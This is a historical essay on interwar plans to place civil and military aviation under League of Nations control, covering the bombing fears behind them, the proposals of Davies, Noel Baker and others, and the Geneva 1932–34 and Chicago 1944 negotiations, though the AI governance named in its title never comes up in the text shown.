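# Interwar plans to internationalize aviation and their use as a model for governing AI

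## Why aviation seemed to need international control

Between 1920 and 1945 politicians, campaigners and writers, most of them British, proposed taking aircraft away from national governments and giving them to an international body. In the strongest version, which the historian Waqar Zaidi describes in *Technological Internationalism* (2021), states would have handed their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and kept only light aircraft. The League would have run its own airline and used its own air force to enforce international law and police disarmament agreements. No government carried out any version of the idea.

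The League of Nations was an association of states, founded in 1920 after the First World War to keep the peace. It had no troops or aircraft. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, allowed members to take joint military action against an aggressor, but each government decided for itself whether to take part, and they never used the procedure, as Brett Holman notes in *World police for world peace* (2010). Supporters of an international air force, sometimes called an air police, wanted it to fill that gap. Most of them also wanted the League to take over the airlines, a demand usually called the internationalization of civil aviation. This second demand needs more explanation because an airliner is not a weapon. It also conflicted with laws that states had only just made.

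### The law of the air after 1919

Before the First World War, some lawyers argued for complete freedom to fly, others for complete state sovereignty over the air, and many for something in between. The war settled the question in practice in favour of sovereignty. Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, describe how the Netherlands closed its airspace on 3 August 1914 and shot down foreign aircraft that ignored the ban, and how other neutral countries protested at every intrusion. When governments met in Paris in 1919 to write the first general convention on flying, they put the wartime practice into Article 1, agreeing that every state had "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its territory".

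The rest of the Paris Convention followed from that principle. The parties allowed one another's civil aircraft "innocent passage" in peacetime, but as a privilege, not a right. An airline needed the consent of every state along a regular route, and governments soon saw that their airspace was worth money and bargained hard over it. A state could close areas to foreign aircraft for military reasons, and shortly before the Second World War Italy closed its entire northern frontier. Military aircraft could not enter another country without special permission. Each aircraft had the nationality of the state that registered it, and under the original text a state could register only aircraft owned entirely by its own nationals.

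The Convention created an international authority, the International Commission for Air Navigation, which began work in 1922 under the direction of the League. Its members could change the technical annexes by a three-quarters vote. These covered matters such as airworthiness certificates, pilots' licenses, log books, signals, maps and weather reports. The commission had no control over who owned aircraft or how many bombers a state kept, and it could not alter the main articles without the states' formal agreement. Spain refused to ratify even this limited authority because it would have had fewer votes on the commission than France or Italy, which suggests that governments were likely to resist a request to hand over their air forces.

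So the internationalists' plans went against the basic rule of air law rather than simply extending the commission's work. An international air force would have to cross frontiers with or without the consent of the states below. A League airline would need aircraft that belonged to no nation, which the 1919 text made no provision for. Article 38 also left every state free to act as it liked once war broke out, the moment the internationalists cared about most. Governments would need a very strong reason to give up a right they had so recently written down.

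### The knock-out blow

Supporters of international control justified it by pointing to the threat of bombers. Enemy aircraft had raided Britain during the First World War, and afterwards a number of writers argued that the next war would open with a sudden mass attack on cities. According to this theory, known as the "knock-out blow", bombing would break civilian morale and force the government to surrender within days or weeks, before the armies had done much fighting. The attacks might kill or wound millions of civilians.

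The aviation pioneer Claude Grahame-White and the journalist Harry Harper published an early form of the theory in 1916, but Holman gives most of the credit for its popularity to Brigadier-General P.R.C. Groves, who had represented Britain on air questions at the League. In a series of articles in *The Times* in March 1922, Groves predicted that each side in a war would immediately attack the other's dockyards, arsenals and great cities with high explosive, incendiaries and poison gas. The articles, which also revealed how small the Royal Air Force (RAF) was compared with the French air force, caused a stir.

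The evidence for all this was thin. Groves wrote that "the air raids of the past are no guide" to future ones, but those were the only raids anybody could study. The theory rested on a projection from the growing numbers and power of aircraft, which nobody could check without a war. When the war came, the German bombing of 1940–41 did not make Britain surrender. But in the 1920s and early 1930s the left accepted the theory about as readily as the right, and they disagreed mainly about the remedy. Groves and other writers, mostly conservatives, wanted an RAF as large as the biggest air force within range of Britain, while many on the left wanted disarmament. Holman presents internationalization as a middle way that drew support from both camps.

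The most famous statement of the fear of bombing came from Stanley Baldwin on 10 November 1932, at the end of a House of Commons debate on disarmament: "The bomber will always get through." Baldwin had twice been prime minister and would be again. At the time he was Lord President of the Council, a cabinet post with no major duties, but he was important because he led the Conservatives, by far the largest party in the governing coalition. The history blog Airminded (2007) has transcribed the whole speech.

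Baldwin based that line on arithmetic. He argued that bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud. They could never put up enough aircraft to have much chance of catching the bombers. He concluded that the only defense was to kill more women and children than the enemy did, and faster.

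He then rejected most of the remedies that diplomats had been discussing at the disarmament conference in Geneva. He argued that if governments limited the size of aircraft, scientists would work on smaller and more powerful bombs. A ban on bombing civilians could not last while munitions factories were worth attacking. He also distrusted a total ban on bombing, because a desperate man will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. He reminded the House that Britain had protested against the first use of gas and the first bombing of towns in the First World War, but had soon done both itself.

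The remaining option was to abolish air forces, which Baldwin said he favored if it was possible. But he warned that "in civil aviation you have your potential bombers". He wanted the countries with air forces, together with Germany, which had none, to work out whether they could control civil aviation well enough to make disarmament feasible. He was not very hopeful, and said of the phrase "international control" that "nobody knows quite what it means".

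Advocates of air power later used Baldwin's words to promote the bomber as a war-winning weapon. *The Air Threat*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, treats this as a misunderstanding of a speech about disarmament, and the full text supports that reading. A week after the speech, the government proposed examining whether international control of civil aviation was practicable. But when Captain Harold Balfour, a Conservative member, asked the following March how control would affect the Empire's airlines, Baldwin replied that it must not hamper the fullest development of aviation (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 13 March 1933). With that condition, he could support international control in principle and still reject almost any actual scheme.

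### Convertibility

Baldwin's remark about potential bombers was a brief version of the claim known as convertibility, that a state could quickly turn its airliners into bombers. The argument for international control of airlines starts from this claim.

1. To strike a knock-out blow, a state needs aircraft that can carry heavy loads as far as the enemy's cities.
2. Large airliners can do this, and a state can fit them with bombs at short notice.
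3. So a state that gives up its air force but keeps its airlines still has the means to strike.
4. If every state has given up its air force, the victim has no fighters to meet the attack and no bombers with which to threaten a reply.
5. So the abolition of air forces brings security only if somebody also takes large civil aircraft out of national hands.

The second step is a claim about engineering that Baldwin asserted without argument. The fourth matters more than it seems to. Philip Noel Baker, one of the leading campaigners for an international air force, thought that converted airliners would be greatly inferior to purpose-built military aircraft. They might therefore add little to the danger while countries had air forces, but if air forces were abolished, they would be the best bombers anyone had. On this view, convertibility becomes a bigger problem as disarmament advances, so the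 people who most wanted to abolish air forces had the most reason to worry about airlines.

Groves had pointed out in 1922 that Britain's airlines were few and weak compared with those on the Continent, so if every country scrapped its air force, Britain could end up more exposed than its neighbors. He proposed subsidizing British civil aviation in peacetime so that it could supply a huge bomber fleet in wartime at less cost than a bigger RAF. The internationalists agreed that airliners could be converted into bombers, but concluded that aviation should be put under international control. Convertibility supports that conclusion only for someone who has already decided that national air forces should be abolished.

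By the 1930s, Holman finds, proposals to internationalize air forces almost always came with proposals to internationalize civil aviation. As late as 1937, a petition to the House of Commons, recorded in Hansard for 15 March, urged members to prepare a scheme to put civil aviation under international ownership, "thus paving the way for complete air disarmament". The exemption for light aircraft fits the same reasoning, since they could not carry enough bombs to matter.

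Even if bombers were abolished, a government might seize the League's airliners on its own soil and arm them. Most planners therefore also wanted an international air force to guard against this.

### Technological internationalism

Holman attributes the popularity of these ideas to the combination, after 1918, of the old liberal belief that international law could prevent war and the new belief that nothing could stop the bomber. Zaidi thinks this explanation is incomplete. He made his case in *'Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization'* (2011), a *Journal of Contemporary History* article on proposals for the control of aviation from 1920 to 1945. His book *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021) draws on parts of the article in four chapters and continues to 1950 to include atomic energy.

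Zaidi argues in *Controlling Scientific War* (2021), the second chapter of the book, that what internationalists meant by disarmament changed in the 1920s. They came to think of weapons as products of modern science, and so saw disarmament as a technical job for experts backed by a powerful international organization. Their demands grew in the early 1930s, and the most radical plans would have transferred whole airlines and air forces to the League. In the next chapter, *The Shape of Things to Come*, Zaidi says campaigners argued that both civil and military flying had to be controlled because civil aircraft could be converted to military use. He argues that the plans reflected Britain's enthusiasm for flying and its strength in the air, as well as the fear of bombing and the rise of German aviation.

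Zaidi and Holman differ partly in emphasis, since Holman also describes a hope that aircraft could keep the peace. But Zaidi's version explains why these internationalists hoped a world airline would bind nations together through trade and communication, which fear does not explain. Frightened people might be expected to ask for a ban on flying. Baldwin, who was frightened, thought a ban hopeless because mankind had never gone back on an invention, and someone who reasoned like that could arrive at a League monopoly of bombers through fear alone.

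Zaidi calls this outlook technological internationalism. Its adherents believed that the new machines made a new world organization necessary, and that the machines and the experts who understood them finally made one possible. They wanted to use aircraft rather than ban them, and they trusted aviators, engineers and international officials to manage them better than diplomats could. This belief was partly self-interested because, as Zaidi points out, the internationalists were promoting themselves as the experts.

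They were also willing to use force. If an international air force bombed an aggressor, they would call it a police action under law, not war, much as a constable who uses force against a burglar is not committing assault. Zaidi connects this with what historians call liberal militarism, a preference for advanced weapons over mass armies, in the belief that machines would save lives and keep democracy at home free of military habits.

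Some of the internationalists' confidence came from the colonies. The RAF was already using aircraft to hold territory in Iraq and on the north-west frontier of India, apparently successfully and cheaply, and Zaidi argues that internationalists hoped to apply the lesson to Europe. The lesson was doubtful because the people being bombed in Iraq had no aircraft to fight back with, while a European power that defied the League might well have both aircraft and the factories to build more.

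Zaidi has strong evidence of what people proposed and how they argued for it. He used government records in Britain and the United States, the private papers of campaigners such as Noel Baker and David Davies, and the files of policy institutes and pressure groups. His bibliography also lists many pamphlets, books and League documents. A historian can compare the private papers with the pamphlets to see where campaigners' private aims differed from their public arguments.

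This material is less help in judging how many people cared, because pamphlets and committee minutes come mostly from people who were already convinced. It cannot settle whether an airliner would have made a useful bomber, which is an engineering question, or whether a League air force would have obeyed the League, since nobody ever formed one. The archives that Zaidi lists are British and American, so they can show only at second hand how the same ideas looked from Berlin, Rome or Moscow. His 2008 doctoral thesis also covered France, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *International Scholar Waqar Zaidi*. France matters here because its government put an official plan before the Geneva conference in 1932.

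## What the published plans proposed

By then British writers had been publishing plans of their own for ten years. The first plans left every air force under its own government. In 1922 Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative politician who had helped to create the League, proposed that its members guarantee one another's defense and earmark large numbers of aircraft "to be ready to crush anyone who ventured on a sudden air attack". According to Holman, Groves called this the most promising suggestion any League member had made. In 1927 Noel Baker, then a professor of international relations in London, proposed adding skeleton bases and depots where foreign squadrons could land when they came to help.

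The same year, the psychologist William McDougall went much further. He wanted every country to disband its air force. A fairly small international force would replace them, stationed at a few well-chosen centers. He thought no nation would try to resist it, since it would be the only air force in the world. The international court would send it against any state that broke the peace while a dispute was under arbitration.

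In *The Conquest of War*, McDougall first considered gentler methods, including the economic boycott, which the League's Covenant also provided for. He thought boycotts were weak because countries were forming blocs that could do without outside supplies, and because traders could make huge profits by breaking them. He also thought that aggressors had less to fear from defeat than in the past, since the victors now had to feed and rebuild a beaten country in their own interest, and that a government might therefore gamble on a quick attack.

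Under Cecil's plan, each government would have controlled its own squadrons and could have withheld them in a crisis. McDougall's force would have removed that risk, but nobody could have stopped it if the wrong people took control of it. The debate in the 1930s was mostly about which of these dangers to accept.

### Davies and the New Commonwealth

David Davies, a rich Welsh philanthropist and former Liberal MP, published *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* in 1930, and it became the standard book on the subject. The Spectator (1930) noted its 700 large pages and described its picture of the world as "one big mutual insurance society".

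Davies argued that enforcement had to come before disarmament, and disarmament before international justice, according to Aberystwyth University's summary of his book *The Problem of the Twentieth Century*. States would not rely on courts while they had armies to fight with. They would not give up their armies until they felt safe, and they would not feel safe until they could count on somebody to punish an attacker. Davies thought the disarmament conferences had taken these steps in the wrong order.

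He also proposed a rule, the principle of differentiation, for deciding which weapons to transfer. States would keep the fairly weak weapons needed for order at home and hand the international authority the much stronger ones that science had now produced, which were useful only for war. In a Lords debate in April 1934, he named the submarine, the aeroplane, the tank and poison gas as the new weapons of the previous thirty years (Hansard 1934).

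*Solving the 'Problem' of the Twentieth Century* (Lawry, 2022) describes the institutions Davies proposed. A tribunal of statesmen, lawyers and technical experts would hear disputes, including claims to change frontiers. An executive, with permanent seats for the great powers and rotating seats for smaller countries, would give orders to the police force. Davies considered raising the force from national quotas or keeping it permanently mobilized, and decided to combine the two. A permanent force would act rapidly, and national contingents would reinforce it. The contingents would keep order at home in peacetime and be too weak to overwhelm the permanent force. A "high constable" would command from Palestine, with further bases at places such as Gibraltar and Panama.

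Davies laid down five principles for the force:

1. It must be stronger than any possible enemy, including states outside the League.
2. It may not interfere in the domestic affairs of League members.
3. It protects only those members that contribute to it.
4. The League commands it as a single force.
5. It includes land, sea and air forces, so that no country has to give up a large navy while another keeps a large army.

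In 1930 Davies thought aircraft could not yet do the police force's work alone. But the publications of the New Commonwealth Society, which he founded in 1932 to campaign for the force, dealt almost entirely with aircraft. By 1934 he was writing that a nation with mastery of the air could easily kill everyone in a hostile country. That year the society presented a full scheme for an international air force to a peace congress in Brussels.

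Helena Swanwick, a pacifist who had led the British section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, was one of the scheme's sharpest critics. *Pooled Security* (Swanwick, 1934) describes a new authority made up of experts rather than government representatives, which would decide by majority vote and could make laws and wage wars. She rejected the comparison with domestic police and courts. A judge, she argued, need not consider the consequences of a verdict, but a state judging another state has to think about its alliances and trade. If the verdict might mean war, governments would distort it or avoid giving one, as she suspected the League Council had done after Japan invaded Manchuria.

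Davies meant his tribunal to solve this problem by taking judgment away from governments. Swanwick did not think it would, because the great powers would agree to his plan only if they expected to control the majority. Her argument is persuasive when applied to the League's record, but less so against independent judges. The League already had such judges at the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague, but it had no standing tribunal for disputes that did not suit that court. Davies wanted his tribunal to settle those disputes, though somebody would still have had to appoint its members.

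In the Lords debate, Lord Ponsonby, who led the Labour peers, asked who would recruit the force, supply its weapons and command it. He expected smaller countries to complain if the commanders came from the great powers, so he imagined a Czechoslovak general, a Dutch admiral and a Portuguese air marshal. Davies replied that the French Foreign Legion had no trouble finding recruits all over Europe, and that licensed arms firms could sell only to the international authority. He would leave the rest to experts once governments had accepted the principle.

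Ponsonby's hardest question was who would order the force into action. Davies's book gave this task to the executive, but Ponsonby believed that governments would never agree to name a friend or trading partner as the aggressor. Another peer worried instead that a commander who thought the politicians were about to get his force destroyed might take over the government, as the Praetorian Guard had done in ancient Rome.

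### Noel Baker's air police

Cecil told the Lords that Davies's full scheme was outside practical politics, but he liked a narrower one. States would abolish their air forces, accept some international control of airlines, and create a small air force solely to stop anyone from misusing civil aircraft. Noel Baker published the most detailed version in *Challenge to Death*, a 1934 collection of antiwar essays. Holman thinks it was perhaps the most influential plan of the decade.

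The League would recruit, equip and pay a single corps that owed allegiance only to it. The men would come from all over Europe, probably by national quota, and good salaries and pensions would attract the best candidates. Noel Baker proposed that the chief of staff come from a small country such as Sweden or the Netherlands, because no great power would trust an officer from a rival. Ponsonby had made fun of this kind of appointment.

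He put the bases in smaller countries too, so that no powerful government could seize them and turn the League's aircraft on a weaker neighbor. He suggested Sweden, Spain, Greece and perhaps Austria and Switzerland. The bases would have bombproof and gasproof underground hangars, large stores of fuel and ammunition, and anti-aircraft guns. But a small country is easier for a neighbor to overrun. Within four years Spain was in a civil war and Germany had annexed Austria.

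Noel Baker's force would fly fighters and no bombers. Like Baldwin, he had little faith in air defense, but after disarmament his fighters would face only converted airliners, which they could outrun, outclimb and outgun. He thought 1,000 aircraft would be enough for Europe at first and would cost no more than £20 million a year, a fifth of what European countries were spending on their own air forces. Members would share the cost using the League's existing budget formula.

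In peacetime, detachments of the air police would watch for airlines preparing to convert their aircraft. In a crisis, they could monitor troop movements, carry negotiators or patrol a demilitarized zone. If war came, they would intercept raiding aircraft and, most importantly, destroy the aerodromes they flew from. If the raids continued, Noel Baker expected the League to mobilize the rest of the world's airliners, escorted by the air police, and bomb the aggressor's cities until the raids stopped.

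The proposed force was not purely defensive, even though it was to use fighter planes. Philip Mumford, a former RAF officer who wrote a survey of the plans, thought that an interceptor force would inevitably attack military targets, and Noel Baker himself called attacks on aerodromes its strongest weapon. Its final threat of reprisals also depended on turning airliners into bombers, which the force was supposed to prevent.

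Swanwick liked this plan much better than Davies's. After hearing Noel Baker present a version in Brussels, she wrote that his corps might fairly be called police. But she doubted that anyone could quickly decide who the aggressor was, or that the scheme could begin in Europe alone. Britain could not give up its military aircraft while Japan kept its own, and Japan would not disarm before the United States did.

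In an earlier pamphlet she had made a more general objection, that the threat of force might cause the war it was meant to prevent. A government that expected the League to rule against it might attack before the ruling. Noel Baker believed the presence of the air police would deter an attack. Neither had any evidence. An attacker would gain less by striking first against Noel Baker's force than against most others, because his plan assumed the attacker would have only converted airliners. The attacker would gain more if it still had an air force.

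### World Airways

In *Britain's Air Policy* (1935), the newspaper editor Jonathan Griffin summarized a scheme for the airlines designed by a committee he had served as secretary. The transport ministers of the countries at the disarmament conference would form an International Directorate of Aviation. Under the directorate, a corporation called World Airways would own every aircraft and aerodrome, along with the spare parts and ground equipment. The corporation would fly the main routes itself and could license private companies to run minor ones.

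No more than 10 percent of World Airways' staff could come from any one country. The public would buy its stock at post offices. The company could not insure its aircraft and aerodromes against war, so shareholders would lose money in any war that damaged this property, even a distant one. The committee hoped to give ordinary people a financial reason to want peace everywhere.

If a war did break out, the conference countries not involved in it could vote by a two-thirds majority to use the world's civil aircraft against a state they judged guilty of aggression, turning World Airways into a makeshift air force. This is hard to reconcile with the fear behind the scheme, that bombing could defeat a country within days. Dozens of governments would have very little time to identify the aggressor, vote, and fit out the airliners. Griffin's committee could reply that an aggressor without an air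 force or an airline would have few aircraft to bomb with.

Griffin thought that the more fully countries internationalized their airlines, the less they would need an international air force, and vice versa. Most campaigners wanted both, but Swanwick wanted only to internationalize the airlines. In *Frankenstein and His Monster*, Swanwick (1934) argues that a multinational staff would notice any preparations for war, and that suspending a country from the world's air routes would be punishment enough because of the trade it would lose.

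She also thought that campaigning for an air force would wreck the plan for the airlines. The United States and the Soviet Union objected to military sanctions, so they would reject any agreement that included a League air force, and Japan would then stay out too. Without those three countries, a general abolition of air forces would be impossible, and no state would merge its airlines into a world company while others kept their bombers.

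The Conservative MP Harold Balfour objected to international ownership itself, saying that Britain could not give up its right to develop aviation for its own needs. World Airways would have taken that right from Britain when it had an empire to connect, and a guarantee against bombing would not have answered his objection.

### What happens when powers stay outside

By 1937 Germany and Italy were clearly not going to join an international air force, so L.E.O. Charlton, a retired RAF air commodore and a socialist, changed the design in *The Menace of the Clouds*. He proposed a force of about 3,000 aircraft, one third larger than the biggest remaining national air force. Its main base would be in Tunis, within bomber range of most of the likely aggressors, and each unit would mix men of different nationalities to build an international spirit.

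Noel Baker's and Charlton's figures together give a rough cost of leaving great powers outside, though the calculations here are not theirs. Noel Baker's budget works out to £20,000 a year per aircraft, and Charlton's margin implies that the largest outside air force had about 2,250 aircraft.

| Situation | Outside aircraft | International force | Yearly cost at £20,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| National air forces abolished (Noel Baker) | None | 1,000 | £20 million |
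| One large air force outside (Charlton) | 2,250 | 3,000 | £60 million |
| That air force grows to 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | £80 million |
| Two air forces of 2,250 act together | 4,500 | 6,000 | £120 million |

The last case matters because Charlton's margin covered only the largest single rival, and Germany and Italy might have fought together. The international force would then cost more than the roughly £100 million that all of Europe was spending on air forces when Noel Baker wrote. An outside power could also raise the cost by adding aircraft, since the international force would need four more for every three the outside power added.

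The two forces are not strictly comparable. Noel Baker's would have had only fighters, while Charlton's would also have had bombers, which cost more. Prices and aircraft also changed between 1934 and 1937. Members of either scheme would have saved what they had been spending on their own air forces, but countries outside Charlton's would have kept spending on theirs. Even so, the table suggests that Noel Baker's force was cheap mainly because he assumed that everyone had disarmed.

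Charlton was also willing to have the international force bomb an aggressor. His book ends with a story in which Italy attacks Egypt and the force bombs Italian ports and dams. The bombing is a knock-out blow for the League, causing a panic that ends the war and leads to universal peace. A year later, after the Munich conference, he admitted that the force might need five to seven years to become efficient, and he called for Britain to rearm faster.

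### A world state

J.M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, thought all these plans got the order wrong. An international air force would need somebody with the authority to decide on war and peace, so the League would have to become a superstate first. Governments had refused even smaller steps, letting two agreements to strengthen the League fail, the Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 and the Geneva Protocol of 1924. Spaight preferred regional pacts like the Locarno treaties of 1925, in which Britain and other countries guaranteed the frontiers between Germany and its western neighbors. Such pacts already combined national air forces indirectly.

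Davies replied that League members had given up the unlimited right to go to war when they signed the Covenant, so an air force would take no further rights from them. This does not quite answer Spaight, because under the Covenant each government still decided for itself whether to fight. McDougall gave a better answer in *The Conquest of War*, where he calls the superstate a "bogey" and argues that nations need give up only the freedom to attack one another. He compares this to citizens giving up the duel and the blood feud, which made them freer. But citizens gave those up to a state, and Spaight had said that the League was not one.

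H.G. Wells welcomed a world state. In his novel *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), airmen begin to rebuild civilization after a catastrophic war through a body called Air and Sea Control, which runs the world's transport. It later becomes the Air Dictatorship, a benevolent but authoritarian government that rules through its monopoly of air power. The 1936 film *Things to Come* brought a version of this story to a much larger audience. Wells concluded from McDougall's premise that if nobody can resist the only air force in the world, the people who control it can govern.

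The communist journalist Tom Wintringham asked why anyone expected such people to be kind. He called the idea of a friendly world police "slightly ludicrous suburbanism" because it came naturally to people in comfortable districts but not to workers who had experienced police violence. Davies's ban on interference in domestic affairs was meant to limit this danger. But Clement Attlee, then Labour's deputy leader, suggested in his own outline that the force might keep order "in unquiet areas on the borders of civilisation", as the RAF was doing in Iraq.

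Wells called again in 1940 for a world authority to control the air. George Orwell replied the next year that sensible people had agreed with Wells for decades and that their agreement did not help. "The whole question is how we are to get it", he wrote, adding that none of the five great military powers would think of submitting to such an authority. In 1934 Davies had proposed starting with the willing countries and letting others join later on equal terms. Charlton's figures show how expensive that would have become if the strongest countries had stayed out.

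### Support for the plans

The idea spread despite these objections. The League of Nations Union, the largest pressure group in Britain, avoided the subject in 1932 for fear of upsetting its Conservative members, but adopted a version of the air force proposal in November 1934. Labour promised in its 1935 manifesto to propose an international air police to other nations. *Order or Chaos*, an article in the Catholic journal *Blackfriars*, placed Davies's main thesis within Christian social teaching. The New Commonwealth Society had only about 2,000 members in 1937, according to Lawry, because it deliberately recruited among the elite. Its parliamentary group reached 82 members within a year.

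Winston Churchill became president of the New Commonwealth Society's British section in May 1936. He had written in 1929 that the League's founders missed a chance to reserve air power for the League. In a 1937 speech, quoted in the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *New Commonwealth Collected Records*, he described the society as one of the few peace societies to advocate "the use of force, if possible overwhelming force". Lawry concedes that Churchill may have wanted a platform against the government, but notes that the League of Nations Union would have asked less of him. Churchill was also campaigning for Britain to rearm faster, so his presidency is weak evidence that he would have given up national control of the RAF.

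Davies claimed wider support from the Peace Ballot of 1934–35, an unofficial vote of about 11 million people. Nearly 59 percent backed military measures against an aggressor, but that did not amount to support for a League air force with bases in Palestine. Swanwick had complained in May 1934 about campaigners who asked people to support cooperation for peace and then counted the answers as support for a League army.

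The government's spokesman in the 1934 Lords debate had served on the Allied military staff at Versailles in early 1918. The staff expected a heavy German attack and proposed a shared reserve of six British and twelve French divisions under an inter-Allied board. The governments approved the plan, but the British and French commanders-in-chief then refused to hand over the divisions.

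## What happened when governments negotiated

Governments first negotiated over internationalizing aviation at the League's disarmament conference, which opened in Geneva in February 1932. They returned to the question in 1944, when they planned the future of the airlines at Chicago and drafted the outline of the United Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. The records of these talks show what each government proposed to the others, but some governments privately took their own proposals much less seriously.

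### Geneva, 1932–34

The French war minister, André Tardieu, announced his country's plan before the general debate began. The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) divided aircraft by unladen weight and left the limits x, y and z for experts to set.

| Aircraft | Who could have them |
|---|---|
| Civil aircraft above x tons | Only an international air service under the League |
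| Military aircraft above y tons | Only the League's own air force |
| Military aircraft between z and y tons | States that promised to lend them to the League against an aggressor |
| Military aircraft below z tons | Any state entitled to an air force |

The League could requisition the international airliners at any time. France proposed sharing orders for new airliners fairly among national manufacturers to make this more acceptable to industry. States could also run special lines to their colonies if the League approved the aircraft. A separate police force would consist of national contingents, to which France offered a brigade, a light naval division and a group of fighters and reconnaissance aircraft.

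France asked for less than Noel Baker or McDougall, since every country would keep part of its air force. An escape clause also let a state bombed in breach of the new rules take back the aircraft it had promised to the League simply by notifying the League. That was reasonable if the League was slow to act, but a government could falsely claim to have been bombed, and the League would lose those aircraft just as the fighting began.

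The political conditions were harder to accept than the weight limits. France wanted compulsory arbitration, a definition of aggression, inspection of armaments, and a guarantee that whoever controlled the force would decide quickly. Nothing would take effect until every party had ratified the final convention. The Spectator (1932) objected that an armed superstate contradicted the whole intention of the Covenant, and doubted that France itself was ready to give up so much independence.

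The French asked for guarantees partly because an earlier one had never taken effect. In 1919 they gave up their demand to occupy the Rhineland permanently in return for a British and American promise to defend them against Germany. The US Senate refused to ratify the promise and Britain then dropped it too, as T.R. Davies (2004) recounts in *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*. In December 1931, two months before the conference, the British cabinet decided to offer no guarantees in Europe beyond the Locarno treaties.

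It is unclear whether France meant its plan seriously. Louis Aubert, who helped devise it, privately called its central idea of common action against aggressors "unreal", but "real as a tactic" for winning over public opinion. His remark is stronger evidence of his own view than of what France would have done if others had accepted the plan. Britain ignored it, so France's intentions were never tested.

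The delegates accepted the argument from convertibility. According to the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (April 1932), the conference's Air Commission agreed that any reduction of air forces depended on preventing countries from using civil aircraft for war. In July the conference resolved to support a ban on bombing with four measures, which a later paper lists (League of Nations, 1932): limits on the number of military aircraft, limits on their characteristics, regulation and publicity for civil aircraft, and an international regime for any civil aircraft exceeding the limits.

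This was a success for the campaigners, but it also gave governments a reason for delay. Opponents of air disarmament could now insist on settling the question of airlines first, which let opponents of international airlines block both. When the newspaper report *Britain's Scheme* appeared in November 1932, Ramsay MacDonald, the British prime minister, already faced a demand in Parliament to reject any control that might impede civil aviation's development.

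In June 1932 President Hoover proposed abolishing bombers, tanks and heavy guns. The German, Soviet and Italian delegations agreed, but France objected that he had offered nothing for its security. Two weeks later the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, rejected a complete ban on aerial bombing. Britain wanted an exemption so it could continue "police bombing" in its empire, such as the RAF's operations in Iraq. According to the historian Dick Richardson, quoted by T.R. Davies, this made the British "the laughing stock of Geneva", since most of the powers favored abolishing both bombers and bombing.

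MacDonald put the exemption into the draft convention he presented in March 1933. Countries would give up bombing except for police purposes in outlying regions. The main powers would keep up to 500 military aircraft each, and Germany would have none. According to the newspaper report *World Disarmament*, Article 35 said a permanent commission would work out how to abolish military aircraft altogether, provided it could find an effective way to supervise civil aircraft. Foreign Office officials privately described MacDonald's plan as a demonstration for domestic consumption.

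By then Germany's demand for equal treatment had become the main problem. The Treaty of Versailles had banned Germany from having an air force and limited its army to 100,000 men. The Germans walked out in July 1932 and came back after Britain, France and the United States accepted the principle of equal rights within a system of security for all. But when the conference met again at the end of January 1933, Hitler had just become chancellor. France knew that Germany was secretly rearming and asked for a four-year trial of the inspection system. Britain agreed in September. Germany left the conference for good on 14 October and then left the League.

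In 1934 Britain proposed that if the commission had not decided on abolition within two years, all countries could have military aircraft. Germany would then have gained a legal air force because other countries had failed to give up theirs. The conference adjourned in June without an agreement.

Historians still disagree about who was to blame for the conference's failure. Major-General Temperley, a British participant, accused France of blindness. Maurice Vaïsse defended the French by pointing to two German invasions since 1870 and to Germany's secret rearmament. Richardson and Carolyn Kitching put much more of the blame on Britain, and T.R. Davies argues that France was more willing than any other country to make concessions. Temperley also disliked the bombing exemption, but did not think it caused the conference to fail. He was probably right, because France and Germany would have disagreed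 about security and equality even if Britain had given up the exemption. But the exemption did help defeat the simplest measure proposed, a total ban on bombing.

### Chicago, 1944

In January 1944 two small allies, Australia and New Zealand, agreed to press for an international authority that would own and operate the aircraft on the world's main routes, much as World Airways would have done. Their plan did not include an international air force, and countries would keep their domestic services.

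The proposal had little chance. By March, The Spectator (1944) had reported that President Roosevelt had rejected the idea. In September the Australian Government told New Zealand's prime minister that the United States, the Soviet Union and apparently China opposed it, and suggested a network of Commonwealth air services instead (*Commonwealth Government to Fraser*, 1944).

Delegates from 52 countries met in Chicago in November. The Soviet Union had withdrawn shortly before, objecting to the presence of Spain, Portugal and Switzerland. Takada's *The Soviet Attitude in the Creation of the Postwar Aviation Order* covers the Soviet absence.

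Australia's aviation minister, Arthur Drakeford, described the debate in *Drakeford to Forde* (1944), a cable to his deputy prime minister. Brazil moved that international ownership was a good objective but it was too early to adopt it. Afghanistan spoke strongly for the Australian and New Zealand plan, and so, to general surprise, did France. The Brazilian motion passed on a voice vote. France then asked the conference to consider trying international ownership on a single main route, to show the world whether it worked. The chairman ruled this out of order on technical grounds.

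Drakeford reported that several other states had dissented from the Brazilian motion, but the newspaper report *Aviation Control* states that only Australia and New Zealand voted against it. Drakeford had an interest in making the defeat look respectable, and there is no count to check because the vote was by voice. Still, the French and Afghan speeches show that the sponsors had some support.

Lord Swinton, who led the British delegation, explained to the House of Lords why the plan had attracted sympathy. According to Hansard for 16 January 1945, he accepted that bombers and airliners were becoming less alike, but said, "It is not the fear that civil aircraft may become bombers that weighs." Countries remembered the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940, when transport aircraft of a civil type had landed large numbers of troops. Troop transport was a better argument for convertibility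 than bombing, because an airliner already carries people. The conference still did not support international ownership.

The delegates spent much more time on a dispute over competition. They divided the rights an airline might want in a foreign country into five "freedoms":

1. to fly across the country;
2. to land there for fuel or repairs;
3. to set down passengers, mail and freight from the airline's home country;
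4. to pick up passengers, mail and freight for the home country;
5. to carry traffic between foreign countries along the route.

The Americans wanted airlines to have all five freedoms of the air, with almost no limit on the number of flights. They would accept an international authority only if its role in commercial matters was advisory. The British offered the first four freedoms on condition that an authority fixed the number of flights on each route, divided them among the countries concerned and kept fares reasonable. Each country's share would depend on how many passengers boarded there. Canada's draft was close to the British position, with an international authority licensing airlines and regulating their services.

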